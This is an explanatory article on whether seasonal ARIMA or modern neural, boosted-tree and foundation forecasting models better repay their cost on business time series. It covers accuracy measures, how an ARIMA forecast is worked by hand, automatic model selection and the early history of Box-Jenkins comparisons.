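# Seasonal ARIMA versus modern forecasting models on business time series: does the added complexity repay its cost?

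## What is being compared, and how is a forecast scored?

Time series forecasting estimates the future values of a quantity from past values recorded at regular intervals. Businesses use it to decide how much stock to order, how many staff to roster and how much revenue to budget for next year. Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA, short for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) is one of the oldest methods still in everyday use. It is a linear model with a few fitted parameters that forecasts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, including those from one seasonal cycle earlier. Many people still call these Box-Jenkins models, after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, the statisticians who set out the approach in 1970.

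Researchers have since built far more flexible models, from small neural networks to very large ones already trained on other people's data. These models can be more accurate, but they can also need more data, computing and skilled labour. Whether the added accuracy justifies these demands depends a good deal on the kind of series and on how one measures accuracy.

### The series a business has

Four years of monthly sales for one product line give 48 numbers. They probably drift up or down over the years (the trend), rise and fall at the same times each year (the seasonality), and also vary in ways nobody can explain (the noise). The seasonal period, *m*, is the number of observations in one cycle. For a yearly pattern, *m* is 12 in monthly data and about 52 in weekly data. Four years contain only four Decembers, so a model's estimate of the Christmas effect is based on four observations.

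Much of the evidence also comes from monthly data. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, describes monthly as the most widely used forecasting frequency and studies the 48,000 monthly series of M4, one of the public forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the 1980s. Catt estimated, for nearly all of these series, how much one month's value reduces uncertainty about a later month's. The typical estimate fell by between 51% and 61%, depending on the category of series, as the gap grew from one month to eighteen, with a temporary rise near twelve months. A forecaster of monthly sales can therefore use both recent months and the same month last year.

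Contest series tend to be longer than the records many firms have. Only eight of those 48,000 series have fewer than 48 months of training data, so a firm with three years of records has less data than almost all of them provide.

Other series behave differently. Three years of hourly electricity load contain more than 26,000 readings, with daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Sales of a single slow-moving item, such as a spare part, are mostly zeros with an occasional order, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand. Share prices come close to a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that the best possible forecast for a true random walk is the latest value. Any model that appears to beat that forecast has been lucky. Success on load data or share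 prices is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast monthly sales well.

### The contenders

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so the forecast for next December is last December's sales. It requires no model fitting, and a model that cannot forecast more accurately than it does should not be used.

Exponential smoothing (ETS) keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving less weight to older data. Theta averages a long-run trend line with a smoothed short-run forecast. It was the most accurate method in M3, the contest before M4. Seasonal ARIMA forecasts from a weighted sum of past values and past forecast errors, usually after subtracting last year's value from this year's. Automatic ARIMA software chooses the form of the model without an analyst.

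A neural network passes recent values through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, which lets it represent patterns that no single weighted sum can. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Trees don't account for time order on their own. An analyst first has to turn the series into a table, with columns such as last month's sales, a recent average and the calendar month (Nikpour, *From ARIMA to Transformers*).

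All of these can be local models, meaning that each series gets its own model. A global model is a single model fitted to many series together, such as one network for every product a retailer sells. A foundation model is a large network that its developer has already trained on a great many series. Users apply it to new series, usually zero-shot, meaning without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a network for tabular data, lists TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 among the leaders on a current public benchmark. A combination averages the forecasts of several models.

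People often sort this list into "statistical" and "machine learning" methods, a split that *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) calls "probably of a tribal nature". In practice, the paper observes, "statistical" has meant exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" more or less everything else. Linearity doesn't separate the two groups, although a common defence of the split is that statistical methods are linear and machine-learning methods are not. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) draws the line roughly there. Exceptions include exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which is nonlinear, and machine-learning methods such as linear support vector regression.

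Januschowski and his co-authors worked at Amazon, and some of them had built a neural forecaster, DeepAR, so they had a stake in the matter. Their point still holds, because the labels don't indicate properties that affect results, such as whether a model is local or global, whether it is linear, and how many parameters it has. The same neural network can learn from one series or from ten thousand, so poor results on single series don't show how it would perform if trained on ten thousand. Januschowski and colleagues note that only models with few free parameters fit reliably on one short series, whereas a global network can have millions.

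### Testing on held-out data

A flexible model can reproduce the noise in the data it was fitted to almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Forecasters therefore fit the model to the earlier part of the record (the training data), forecast the rest (the held-out data), and compare the forecasts with the actual values. The last date in the training data is the forecast origin, and the number of periods ahead being forecast is the horizon. If held-out figures, or data closely related to them, are used in training, the score overstates the model's accuracy. This problem, called leakage, happens easily, and smoothing the whole series before splitting it is enough to cause it.

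Makridakis and colleagues followed the usual contest procedure with 1,045 monthly series from M3, each 81 to 126 months long. They held out the last 18 months of each series, forecast them all from a single date, called the origin, and scored the forecasts. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that with a single origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can put a poor model ahead of a better one. The remedy is to forecast from several successive origins, each time letting the model use the data that have arrived since the previous one.

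A short series supports only a few forecast origins, the dates from which forecasts are made. SAS's *rob hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) gives a rule of thumb of holding out about 20% of the history, and at least enough to cover the horizon. For a 48-month series, 20% is less than ten months, which is too short to test a one-year forecast. If the forecaster requires at least 33 months of training data and a 12-month horizon, the origin can only be month 33, 34, 35 or 36. The four test periods overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than four independent trials would.

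Large collections of series ease the problem. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, forecasts from up to 20 dates for datasets with fewer than ten series, but from only one for those with more than 2,000. This saves computing, but when thousands of products are tested over the same winter, that winter's conditions can affect all their scores. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source forecasting tools, takes a middle course with retail data, forecasting from three dates over 28-day periods that do not overlap and refitting the models each time.

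### Three scores, and one forecast worked by hand

The plainest score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses. It works for one series. Across many it breaks down, because a product that sells in the thousands swamps one that sells in the tens. Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, reviewed the measures then in use, found many of them degenerate in common situations, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, as the standard:

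$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here *y* is the actual value, *ŷ* the forecast, *T* the number of training observations and *H* the horizon. The numerator is the mean absolute error of the forecast. The denominator, in this seasonal version, is the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on the training data.

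The contests have also long used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, which divides each miss by the average of the actual and forecast values:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{(|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|)/2}$$

As an example, suppose a shop has a few years of monthly sales and an invented forecast for the next four months. Over the training years, each month's sales differed from those of the same month a year earlier by 8 units on average.

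| Month | Actual | Model forecast | Miss | Seasonal naive | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 120 | 110 | 10 | 108 | 12 |
| October | 100 | 104 | 4 | 95 | 5 |
| November | 90 | 96 | 6 | 84 | 6 |
| December | 130 | 120 | 10 | 113 | 17 |

The model's misses add up to 30, an average of 7.5, so its MASE is 7.5 / 8 = 0.94. For sMAPE, September contributes 10 / 115, or 8.7%, and the other months contribute 3.9%, 6.5% and 8.0%, for an average of 6.8%.

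The seasonal naive forecast missed by 10 on average, which gives it a MASE of 1.25 and an sMAPE of 9.1%. Its MASE is above 1 because the divisor comes from the training years, and these four months happened to be harder to forecast than usual. Reading a MASE below 1 as "better than naive", as people sometimes do, is therefore only roughly right. The skill score compares a model with a baseline directly, by giving the percentage by which the model's error is lower. Here it is 1 − 7.5/10, or 25%.

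To average over many tasks, Shchur and colleagues use the geometric mean of the error ratios:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

*E* is the model's error on task *r*, *B* is the baseline's error on the same task, and *R* is the number of tasks. A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another gets a skill of exactly zero, which seems fair. (They also cap each ratio between 0.01 and 100, so that one freak result cannot dominate.)

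### Why the choice of measure can change the ranking

Suppose an item sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 units over five weeks. The median is 0 and the mean is 2. A forecast of 0 every week has a mean absolute error of 2, against 3.2 for a forecast of 2. On mean squared error, the forecast of 2 does better, with 16 against 20. In general, the median minimises absolute error and the mean minimises squared error. MASE uses absolute errors, so on series like this one it favours a forecast of zero, which would lead a store never to stock the item. A store with twenty such items would forecast total sales of zero while selling an average of 40 units a week. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* describes some absolute and percentage measures as "inherently nonsensical" for evaluating forecasts that have to add up in this way.

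Each scaled measure also has its own quirks. With actual sales of 100, sMAPE is 10.5% for a forecast of 90 but 9.5% for a forecast of 110, so it penalises low forecasts more than equally large errors on the high side. When actual sales are zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it was 1 or 1,000. MASE becomes unstable if the training data barely change from one year to the next, because the divisor approaches zero. Catt found a milder form of this in the M4 data. The typical MASE of exponential smoothing fell from 0.73 in the tenth of series with the weakest dependence on their past to 0.52 in the tenth with the strongest, as it should, but that of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 0.84 to 1.24. Catt attributes the rise to the shrinking divisor. MASE is therefore safer for comparing two models on the same series than for judging which series are easy to forecast.

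Such reversals occur in published results. On M4, DeepAR had a worse sMAPE than Slawek Smyl's winning entry (11.9% against 11.4%) but a better MASE (1.50 against 1.54). In an earlier contest for neural networks, one entry came third on sMAPE and eleventh on MASE.

The choice of accuracy measure probably matters little for ordinary monthly sales well above zero. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the ranking of methods differed only slightly from one measure to another. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, 2025) sees no consensus on the best measure, but also notes that the same method wins on most measures once the sample is large enough. Still, a lead of two or three percent on a single measure is weak evidence that a method is better, and for intermittent items the choice of measure can determine in advance which method scores best.

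### What "complex" means

Some people measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that the software must estimate from data. A seasonal ARIMA model commonly has two to five. The basic neural network in the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues took up to five past values as inputs and had eleven nodes in its middle layer, so it had as many as 78 weights to estimate from series with 63 to 108 training months. Fitting a separate five-parameter model to each of 10,000 products takes 50,000 parameters in total, while one global model fitted to all the products may need far fewer. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) found that global linear models matched or beat state-of-the-art local models, which are fitted to each series separately, with orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

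The 2018 study measured computing as running time relative to the naive forecast. Januschowski and colleagues separated the computing needed to find a suitable model, to train it and to produce each forecast. A firm can train a global model once and use it for many forecasts, whereas standard software for local models re-estimates the parameters for each forecast.

Forecasting also takes human effort, such as cleaning data, building the table of inputs for boosted trees, studying plots to choose an ARIMA form by hand, and monitoring the model for failure. A method that needs an expert's attention may cost more than one that needs a lot of computing but runs by itself. An ARIMA model specified by hand has very few parameters and fits in moments, but specifying it can take an analyst hours. A foundation model with many millions of parameters may need only a few lines of code from its user.

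## How does a seasonal ARIMA model turn past sales into a forecast?

A seasonal ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past sales figures and past forecast errors. According to *Introduction to ARIMA models* (Nau, 2014), electrical engineers developed the underlying filtering methods in the 1930s and 1940s, and Box and Jenkins later made them into a systematic procedure for business and economic data. The sum is easy to calculate, but choosing which past figures and errors to include is harder.

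### Removing the trend and the seasons

The model's weights stay fixed, so they only make sense for a stationary series, which is one whose average, variability and links between neighbouring values don't depend on the date. Monthly sales with a trend and a Christmas peak are not stationary, but the changes in them often are. Calculating these changes is called differencing.

Suppose a shop sold 110 units last November, 150 last December and 120 this November. An ordinary difference subtracts the previous month's sales, which for last December gives 150 − 110 = 40. A seasonal difference subtracts sales from the same month a year earlier, which for this November gives 120 − 110 = 10. An analyst can apply both, and the order doesn't change the result. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, recommends taking the seasonal difference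 first when the seasonal pattern is strong, because that step alone sometimes makes the series stationary.

Differencing shortens the series. Seasonal differencing removes the first twelve months, which have no earlier year to subtract, and ordinary differencing removes one more, so 48 months of sales leave 35 values. Unnecessary differencing also distorts the data. If a series is already pure noise, differencing it makes each random shock enter one value with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, so neighbouring values become correlated. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) recommends differencing as little as possible, since extra differences worsen the forecasts and widen their intervals.

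Differencing stabilizes the level of a series but not the size of its swings. If the Christmas peak grows as the business grows, forecasters usually take logarithms of sales before differencing, so that the differences are close to percentage changes.

### Past values and past errors

The autoregressive ("AR") part forecasts from recent values of the differenced series. With a single weight of 0.5, a change that was 10 units above average this month adds 5 to the forecast change for next month and 2.5 to the forecast change for the month after. A seasonal autoregressive term uses the value from one year earlier in the same way. Penn State's *Seasonal Models* gives the example of a shop that sells cooling fans. It might predict this August's sales from last August's, and a second seasonal term would add sales from the August before that.

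The moving-average (MA) part uses past forecast errors. The software calculates these by forecasting each month in the sales history from the months before it and recording the difference between the forecast and actual sales. This is unrelated to the moving average used to smooth a chart, which averages neighbouring points.

The simplest case, with one ordinary difference and one error weight, θ, shows what an error term does. *ARIMA Models*, a set of online lecture notes, shows that this model's forecasts match those of simple exponential smoothing, with θ equal to the smoothing weight minus one. If θ is −0.4, the smoothing weight is 0.6, so when sales come in 10 units above forecast, the model raises its estimate of the level by 6 and treats the other 4 as noise.

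The University of Oslo's *ARIMA modelling* derives a seasonal error term by assuming that each month's value is a seasonal level, which drifts slightly from year to year, plus noise. Subtracting last December from this December removes most of the seasonal level but also subtracts last December's noise. A negative weight, Θ, on last December's error removes part of that noise from the forecast.

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA overlap beyond this case, since every linear exponential smoothing model has an ARIMA equivalent. But nonlinear smoothing models, such as those with seasonal effects that multiply the level, have no ARIMA equivalent, and many ARIMA models have no exponential smoothing equivalent. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore call it a myth that ARIMA is the more general family.

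### The notation

Forecasters write a seasonal ARIMA model as (p,d,q)(P,D,Q)<sub>m</sub>. The small letters describe what happens from month to month: *p* past values, *d* ordinary differences and *q* past errors. The capitals count the same three things at steps of one seasonal period, *m*. A backshift symbol, *B*, makes the full equation compact. *B* applied to a value means "the value one period earlier", so *By*<sub>t</sub> is last month's sales, *B*<sup>12</sup>*y*<sub>t</sub> is last year's, and (1 − *B*) is an ordinary difference. The whole model is then

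$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^m)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D\,y_t = c + \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^m)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where ε<sub>t</sub> is the unpredictable shock in month *t*, *c* is an optional constant, and each Greek function is a short list of weights:

$$\phi(B) = 1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p \qquad \Phi(B^m) = 1-\Phi_1B^m-\dots-\Phi_PB^{Pm}$$

$$\theta(B) = 1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q \qquad \Theta(B^m) = 1+\Theta_1B^m+\dots+\Theta_QB^{Qm}$$

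A seasonal ARIMA model multiplies its monthly and seasonal parts, so a model with one monthly and one seasonal error term uses errors from 1, 12 and 13 months back but has only two weights to estimate.

Some familiar forecasting methods are special cases of ARIMA. A model with only one ordinary difference, (0,1,0), is the random walk, and one with only a seasonal difference, (0,0,0)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub>, is the seasonal naive forecast. A procedure for choosing among ARIMA models can therefore choose the seasonal naive forecast if nothing more complex fits well enough.

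### A forecast worked by hand

The best-known seasonal model is (0,1,1)(0,1,1)<sub>12</sub>. People call it the airline model, because Box and Jenkins used it for monthly counts of international airline passengers. It has both kinds of difference, one monthly error weight θ and one seasonal error weight Θ:

$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})\,y_t = (1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^{12})\,\varepsilon_t$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 − *B* − *B*<sup>12</sup> + *B*<sup>13</sup> on the left and 1 + θ*B* + Θ*B*<sup>12</sup> + θΘ*B*<sup>13</sup> on the right. Moving everything except this month's value to the right-hand side gives

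$$y_t = y_{t-1} + y_{t-12} - y_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

To forecast the month after the last observation, *T*, a forecaster sets *t* to *T*+1, puts zero for next month's unknown shock and uses the recorded errors, *e*, for the past ones:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T + y_{T-11} - y_{T-12} + \theta e_T + \Theta e_{T-11} + \theta\Theta e_{T-12}$$

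Take the shop's three sales figures again, with θ = −0.4 and Θ = −0.6. Suppose this November's sales were 5 units above forecast, last December's were 3 below and last November's were 2 above. The forecast for this December is then 160.28:

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| This November's sales | 120 | 1 | 120.00 |
| Last December's sales | 150 | 1 | 150.00 |
| Last November's sales | 110 | −1 | −110.00 |
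| This November's error | 5 | −0.4 | −2.00 |
| Last December's error | −3 | −0.6 | 1.80 |
| Last November's error | 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| **Forecast for this December** | | | **160.28** |

The three sales figures contribute 160, which is this November's 120 plus last year's November-to-December rise of 40. The errors then make small corrections. This November's 5 extra units were partly due to luck, so the forecast subtracts 2. Last December's shortfall was partly due to bad luck, so the forecast adds 1.8. Last November's figure was also a little inflated, which made the rise to December look too small, so the last term adds 0.48.

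For January the forecaster repeats the calculation, using the December forecast in place of December's sales and zero for December's error. If sales this past January were 90, one unit above forecast, the result is 160.28 + 90 − 150 − 0.6 − 0.72 = 98.96. Errors drop out of the calculation as the horizon lengthens, and beyond about a year the forecasts show the same year-on-year growth every month. The model can carry the growth from an unusually good year forward indefinitely, so a firm that has just had one should be wary of its long-range forecasts.

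The invented weights are close to the −0.40 and −0.56 that *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers* gets by fitting the model to the logarithms of the passenger data. Gu (2024), in *Seasonal ARIMA Model*, writes the error terms with minus signs, so the same model would have weights of +0.4 and +0.6. Mixing the two conventions when comparing textbooks or software reverses the monthly and seasonal corrections.

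### Where the prediction interval comes from

A shop can't tell from a single forecast figure how much spare stock to hold. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. It is usually calculated as the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 1.96 if the errors are normally distributed.

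One month ahead, the only unknown in the airline equation is next month's shock. If past shocks had a standard deviation σ of 6 units, the interval for December is 160.28 ± 11.8, or roughly 149 to 172. Further ahead, shocks accumulate. With θ = −0.4, 60% of each month's shock carries over into every later month, so for horizons up to a year the error variance is

$$\text{Var}(h) = \sigma^2\left[1 + (h-1)(1+\theta)^2\right]$$

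At twelve months the bracket equals 4.96, so the standard deviation is 13.4 units and the interval is about ±26 units. The forecast for next November is therefore more than twice as uncertain as the one for next month, even if the model is exactly right.

Dettling (2014), in *Applied Time Series Analysis*, lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast: the future may not resemble the past, the analyst may have chosen the wrong orders, the estimated weights may be off, and random shocks will continue. The formula above covers only the shocks. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that intervals tend to be too narrow because models usually forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. A shop that sets its safety stock from a 95% interval should therefore expect to run out more often than that percentage implies.

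The formula can also give impossible values. Penn State's model for the flow of the Colorado River produced some intervals with negative lower limits. A common fix is to set those limits to zero. If a series is always above zero, modelling its logarithm avoids the problem.

### Choosing the model by hand

In the cycle Box and Jenkins proposed, the analyst identifies a plausible model, estimates its weights, and then checks the residuals, starting again if something is wrong. The analyst produces forecasts only after the model passes this check.

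To identify a model, the analyst first plots the data, transforms it if necessary, and differences it. The analyst then studies the autocorrelation function (ACF), which shows how strongly values correlate with those one, two or more months earlier, and the partial autocorrelation function (PACF), which shows the same correlation after removing the effect of the months in between. If the PACF has a spike at one month and none after, while the ACF fades gradually, one autoregressive term is a natural guess. The reverse pattern suggests an error term. For the seasonal orders, the analyst looks for the same patterns at 12, 24 and 36 months.

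Penn State's river example illustrates this process with 600 months of data. After seasonal differencing, the PACF had a clear spike at one month, which suggested a monthly autoregressive term. The ACF had a cluster of negative spikes around twelve months and little beyond, while the PACF faded across 12, 24 and 36 months. Together, these patterns suggested a seasonal error term. The resulting model was (1,0,0)(0,1,1)<sub>12</sub>. Few business series are that long or that clear. When a series needs both autoregressive and error terms, the charts also don't show how many of each to use. Minitab's *Fit an ARIMA model* says that identification usually requires the analyst's judgement, and this step takes up much of the labour.

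Most software estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the observed data most probable. This gives results similar to minimising the squared one-step errors. Different programs can give slightly different estimates.

For the check, the analyst examines the leftover errors, or residuals. If the model has captured the pattern, they should look like noise. If they still correlate with one another, some forecastable information remains. The Ljung-Box test combines the first *H* residual autocorrelations, *r*<sub>h</sub>, into one number, where *n* is the number of residuals:

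$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{r_h^2}{n-h}$$

If *Q* is large, the analyst returns to the first stage. Several models may pass the test, so passing doesn't prove that a model is the right one. The University of Oslo notes illustrate this with two models of quarterly growth in US national product. One used last quarter's growth with a weight of 0.35, and the other used the last two errors with weights of 0.30 and 0.20. Their residual standard deviations were 0.0095 and 0.0094. Rewriting the first model in terms of past errors gives weights of about 0.35 and 0.12 on the last two, so the models make similar forecasts, and an analyst probably needn't spend long on such a choice.

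### Letting software choose

A company with a thousand product lines can't study two thousand charts every month. Hyndman and Khandakar wrote their automatic procedure for this situation, and for firms where nobody has the training to do it by hand. It became the `auto.arima` function in the statistical language R, and a newer R package, fable, uses a variation of it. For seasonal data it works as follows:

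1. Decide whether to take a seasonal difference. The 2008 version tests whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over the years to need one. The newer version measures how strong the seasonality is, and takes a difference if the score reaches 0.64.
2. Decide how many ordinary differences to take. The software applies the KPSS test, which starts from the assumption that the series is stationary and looks for evidence against it. If it finds enough, the software differences the series and tests again.
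3. Fit four starting models, from one with no autoregressive or error terms at all to (2,d,2)(1,D,1)<sub>m</sub>.
4. Take the best of these and try up to seventeen close relatives, for example with one more or one fewer term of some kind, or with the constant added or removed.
5. Move to any relative with a better score and repeat until none improves on the current model.

The choice of test in step 2 affects forecast accuracy. Most such tests assume that a series needs differencing unless the data show otherwise, which leads to too much differencing. Hyndman compared three tests on the M3 contest data and found that models chosen with the KPSS test gave the best forecasts (R-bloggers, 2014).

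The stepwise search saves a great deal of computing by fitting only some of the possible models, but it can miss the best one. Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible models even with at most three monthly terms and one seasonal term of each kind. In a textbook example on the annual exports of the Central African Republic, the stepwise search picked a model that scored slightly worse than two guessed from the charts, while a full search found one that scored slightly better. All four scores were almost identical, and the point forecasts from the chosen model looked much like a random walk's. According to the documentation in *R/newarima2.R*, the source file for `auto.arima`, the shortcuts are meant for people with many series and should be switched off when analysing just one. For a firm forecasting its total revenue once a month, the extra computing for a full search is trivial.

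According to OTexts, the automated search handles the differencing and chooses the orders, but a person still has to look for unusual observations, decide whether to take logarithms and check the residuals. A mistyped sales figure will go into the model unless someone catches it.

### How the penalty restrains overfitting

To compare models, the software needs a score that measures more than fit to the training data. Adding a term can only improve a model's best fit or leave it unchanged, because the software could always set the new term's weight to zero. A search based on fit alone would therefore keep adding terms until it was modelling noise.

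Testing each candidate on held-out data would be one answer, but a short monthly series provides too few test errors to tell close models apart. The procedure instead scores each model with an information criterion, which sets the fit against the number of parameters. OTexts prefers the corrected Akaike criterion, AICc:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

*L* is the likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed data under the fitted model. *K* is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the shocks, and *T* is the number of observations left after differencing. A lower total is better. The second term adds two for each parameter, and the third adds a further penalty that is large when the series is short.

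With the 35 values left from 48 months after differencing, the penalty is 6.8 for the airline model, which has three parameters, and 21.5 for a model with eight. The larger model is chosen only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 7.4, which means making the observed data about 1,600 times more probable. On a very long series, the threshold would be only 5. The criterion is therefore stricter about extra parameters when the history is short, which suits most business data.

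Extra terms sometimes improve a model. In *Seasonal ARIMA models*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the same textbook, adding a third non-seasonal error term to a model of European retail trade lowered AICc from 74.36 to 68.53, and the residuals then passed the Ljung-Box test. Some analysts prefer the Bayesian criterion, BIC, which adds a penalty of log *T* per parameter instead of 2. With 35 observations the penalty is about 3.6, so BIC tends to choose smaller models than the uncorrected Akaike score.

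These scores can't be used to choose the amount of differencing, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood, so the procedure uses separate tests for that. The scores also penalize each model for its parameters but don't account for the number of models tried, so one of hundreds of candidates may score well by luck. Hyndman has speculated that ARIMA's large choice of models harms its forecasts for this reason, which would help explain some of its losses in the early competitions.

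### Adding prices and promotions

So far the model knows nothing but past sales. A shop knows more than that, including its prices, its promotions and the dates of public holidays. The usual way to include these is a regression whose errors follow an ARIMA model, which CRAN's *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*, the manual for fable, writes as

$$y_t = c + \beta_1x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_kx_{k,t} + z_t$$

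Each *x* is an outside variable, such as the price or a column that is 1 in promotion months and 0 in the rest. Each β is the estimated effect of that variable on sales. The remainder, *z*, follows an ARIMA model with its own trend, seasons and shocks. *Dynamic Regression*, a set of course notes, lists holidays, sales promotions, economic conditions and policy changes as typical variables, and gives ARIMAX and transfer functions as other names for the method.

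Suppose last December's 150 units included 20 that came from a promotion, and the shop plans no promotion this year. The plain airline model still forecasts 160.28 because it treats all of last December's peak as seasonal. If the model includes a promotion variable, its ARIMA part works from 130 instead, and the forecast falls to 140.28 if nothing else changes. If the shop repeats the promotion, the regression adds the 20 units back. For a business whose promotions move from month to month, this correction could easily matter more than the choice of ARIMA orders.

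The method needs future values for every outside variable. A firm sets its own prices and promotions, so it knows these in advance. Next month's weather and competitors' prices have to be forecast, and errors in those forecasts feed into the sales forecast. The software also needs enough past cases to estimate each effect. If a firm had run only three promotions, all in December, the software couldn't separate their effect from that of Christmas.

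### Where the model stops working well

Seasonal ARIMA is linear, so a surprise twice as large changes the forecast by twice as much, whatever the month and whether the surprise was good or bad. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, argue that this prevents ARIMA from capturing complex nonlinear patterns in commodity prices. An analyst who knows the shape of a nonlinear effect can add it to the model. For example, electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria rises in both cold and hot weather, and OTexts' *Complex seasonality* models this with two straight lines that meet at 18 degrees. The analyst can't add effects that nobody has thought of, but more flexible models may capture them.

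The model also allows for only one seasonal period, and works best when that period is short, such as 4 or 12. A shop's daily sales usually have a weekly and a yearly pattern, and the standard model can include only one of them. A yearly pattern in daily data is hard to model even on its own. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* reports that R's ARIMA functions accept periods up to 350 but usually run out of memory above about 200. Seasonal differencing would also compare each day with a single day a year earlier, which may fall on a different weekday, and would use up a full year of data. Weekly data are difficult too, because a year contains about 52.18 weeks and the model needs a whole number.

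The usual remedy is to describe the seasonal pattern with Fourier terms, pairs of smooth waves that go into the regression as outside variables:

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{m}\right), \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{m}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, K$$

The first pair of waves completes one cycle per seasonal period, the second completes two, and so on. Adding pairs allows a more jagged pattern. Three pairs describe a yearly pattern in weekly data with six coefficients. The period needn't be a whole number, and a second set of waves can represent a second seasonal pattern. A non-seasonal ARIMA model then models the short-term movements that remain. In one OTexts example, a model of the number of calls to a North American bank in each five-minute interval had a daily pattern of 169 intervals and a weekly one of 845. It needed 33 parameters, 28 of them for the waves. *A Fourier-Based Dynamic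 Harmonic Regression Framework* (Anirudh, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) also recommends these waves, called Fourier terms, after comparing monthly temperatures in India with daily ones in Melbourne.

This remedy assumes that the seasonal pattern stays the same from year to year, whereas an ordinary seasonal ARIMA model can let it evolve. According to OTexts, this drawback is small except in long series. If the pattern clearly changes, an alternative is TBATS, an automatic method that combines smoothing with waves that can shift over time. According to lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, TBATS is very slow on long series and its intervals are often too wide. *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, another chapter of the earlier edition, favors the ARIMA approach when useful outside variables are available.

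Seasonal ARIMA works poorly for items that sell only occasionally. Its forecast is a weighted sum of zeros and occasional orders, which gives a small fraction of a unit every month, and an interval based on the normal distribution extends below zero. Taking logarithms doesn't help because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Forecasters more often use Croston's method, which smooths the order size and the gap between orders separately, then divides the size by the gap. *Exponential smoothing*, a review of that family of methods, reports several improved versions of Croston's method.

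A sudden, lasting change in sales can cause forecast errors both when it happens and a year later. Imagine that a competitor opens in April and permanently takes 50 units a month from a shop whose sales were otherwise steady. The airline model with the weights used above adjusts quickly at first. Its forecast is 20 units too high for May, 8 too high for June and 3 too high for July. But the model treats part of the 50-unit fall between March and April as seasonal, so its forecast for the following April is 20 units too low. Adding an outside variable that is 0 before the competitor opened and 1 afterwards prevents this second error, provided that someone knows about the competitor, but it could not have predicted the original fall.

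## Did Box-Jenkins models repay their own complexity?

In the 1970s, seasonal ARIMA was the complex method. It needed a trained analyst and expensive computer time, whereas exponential smoothing ran automatically. In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, Makridakis and Hibon (1997) attribute part of the Box-Jenkins approach's popularity to several early studies showing that it could forecast better than the huge econometric models of the time. Nobody had yet established whether it could also beat smoothing, which cost far less.

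### The first comparisons

In an early study published in 1974, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared Box-Jenkins with two other methods on 106 series, and the results favoured Box-Jenkins. Makridakis (1995) says in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* that the study only weakly supported the views of leading statisticians. Newbold and Granger also found that combining forecasts from different methods improved accuracy.

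Some statisticians at the Royal Statistical Society objected to that second finding. In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Hyndman quotes one who called combinations "non-starters". Another, Maurice Priestley, argued that a combination could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate, because an adequate model's forecast would already be the best possible. Jenkins himself held that "model building is best done by the human brain".

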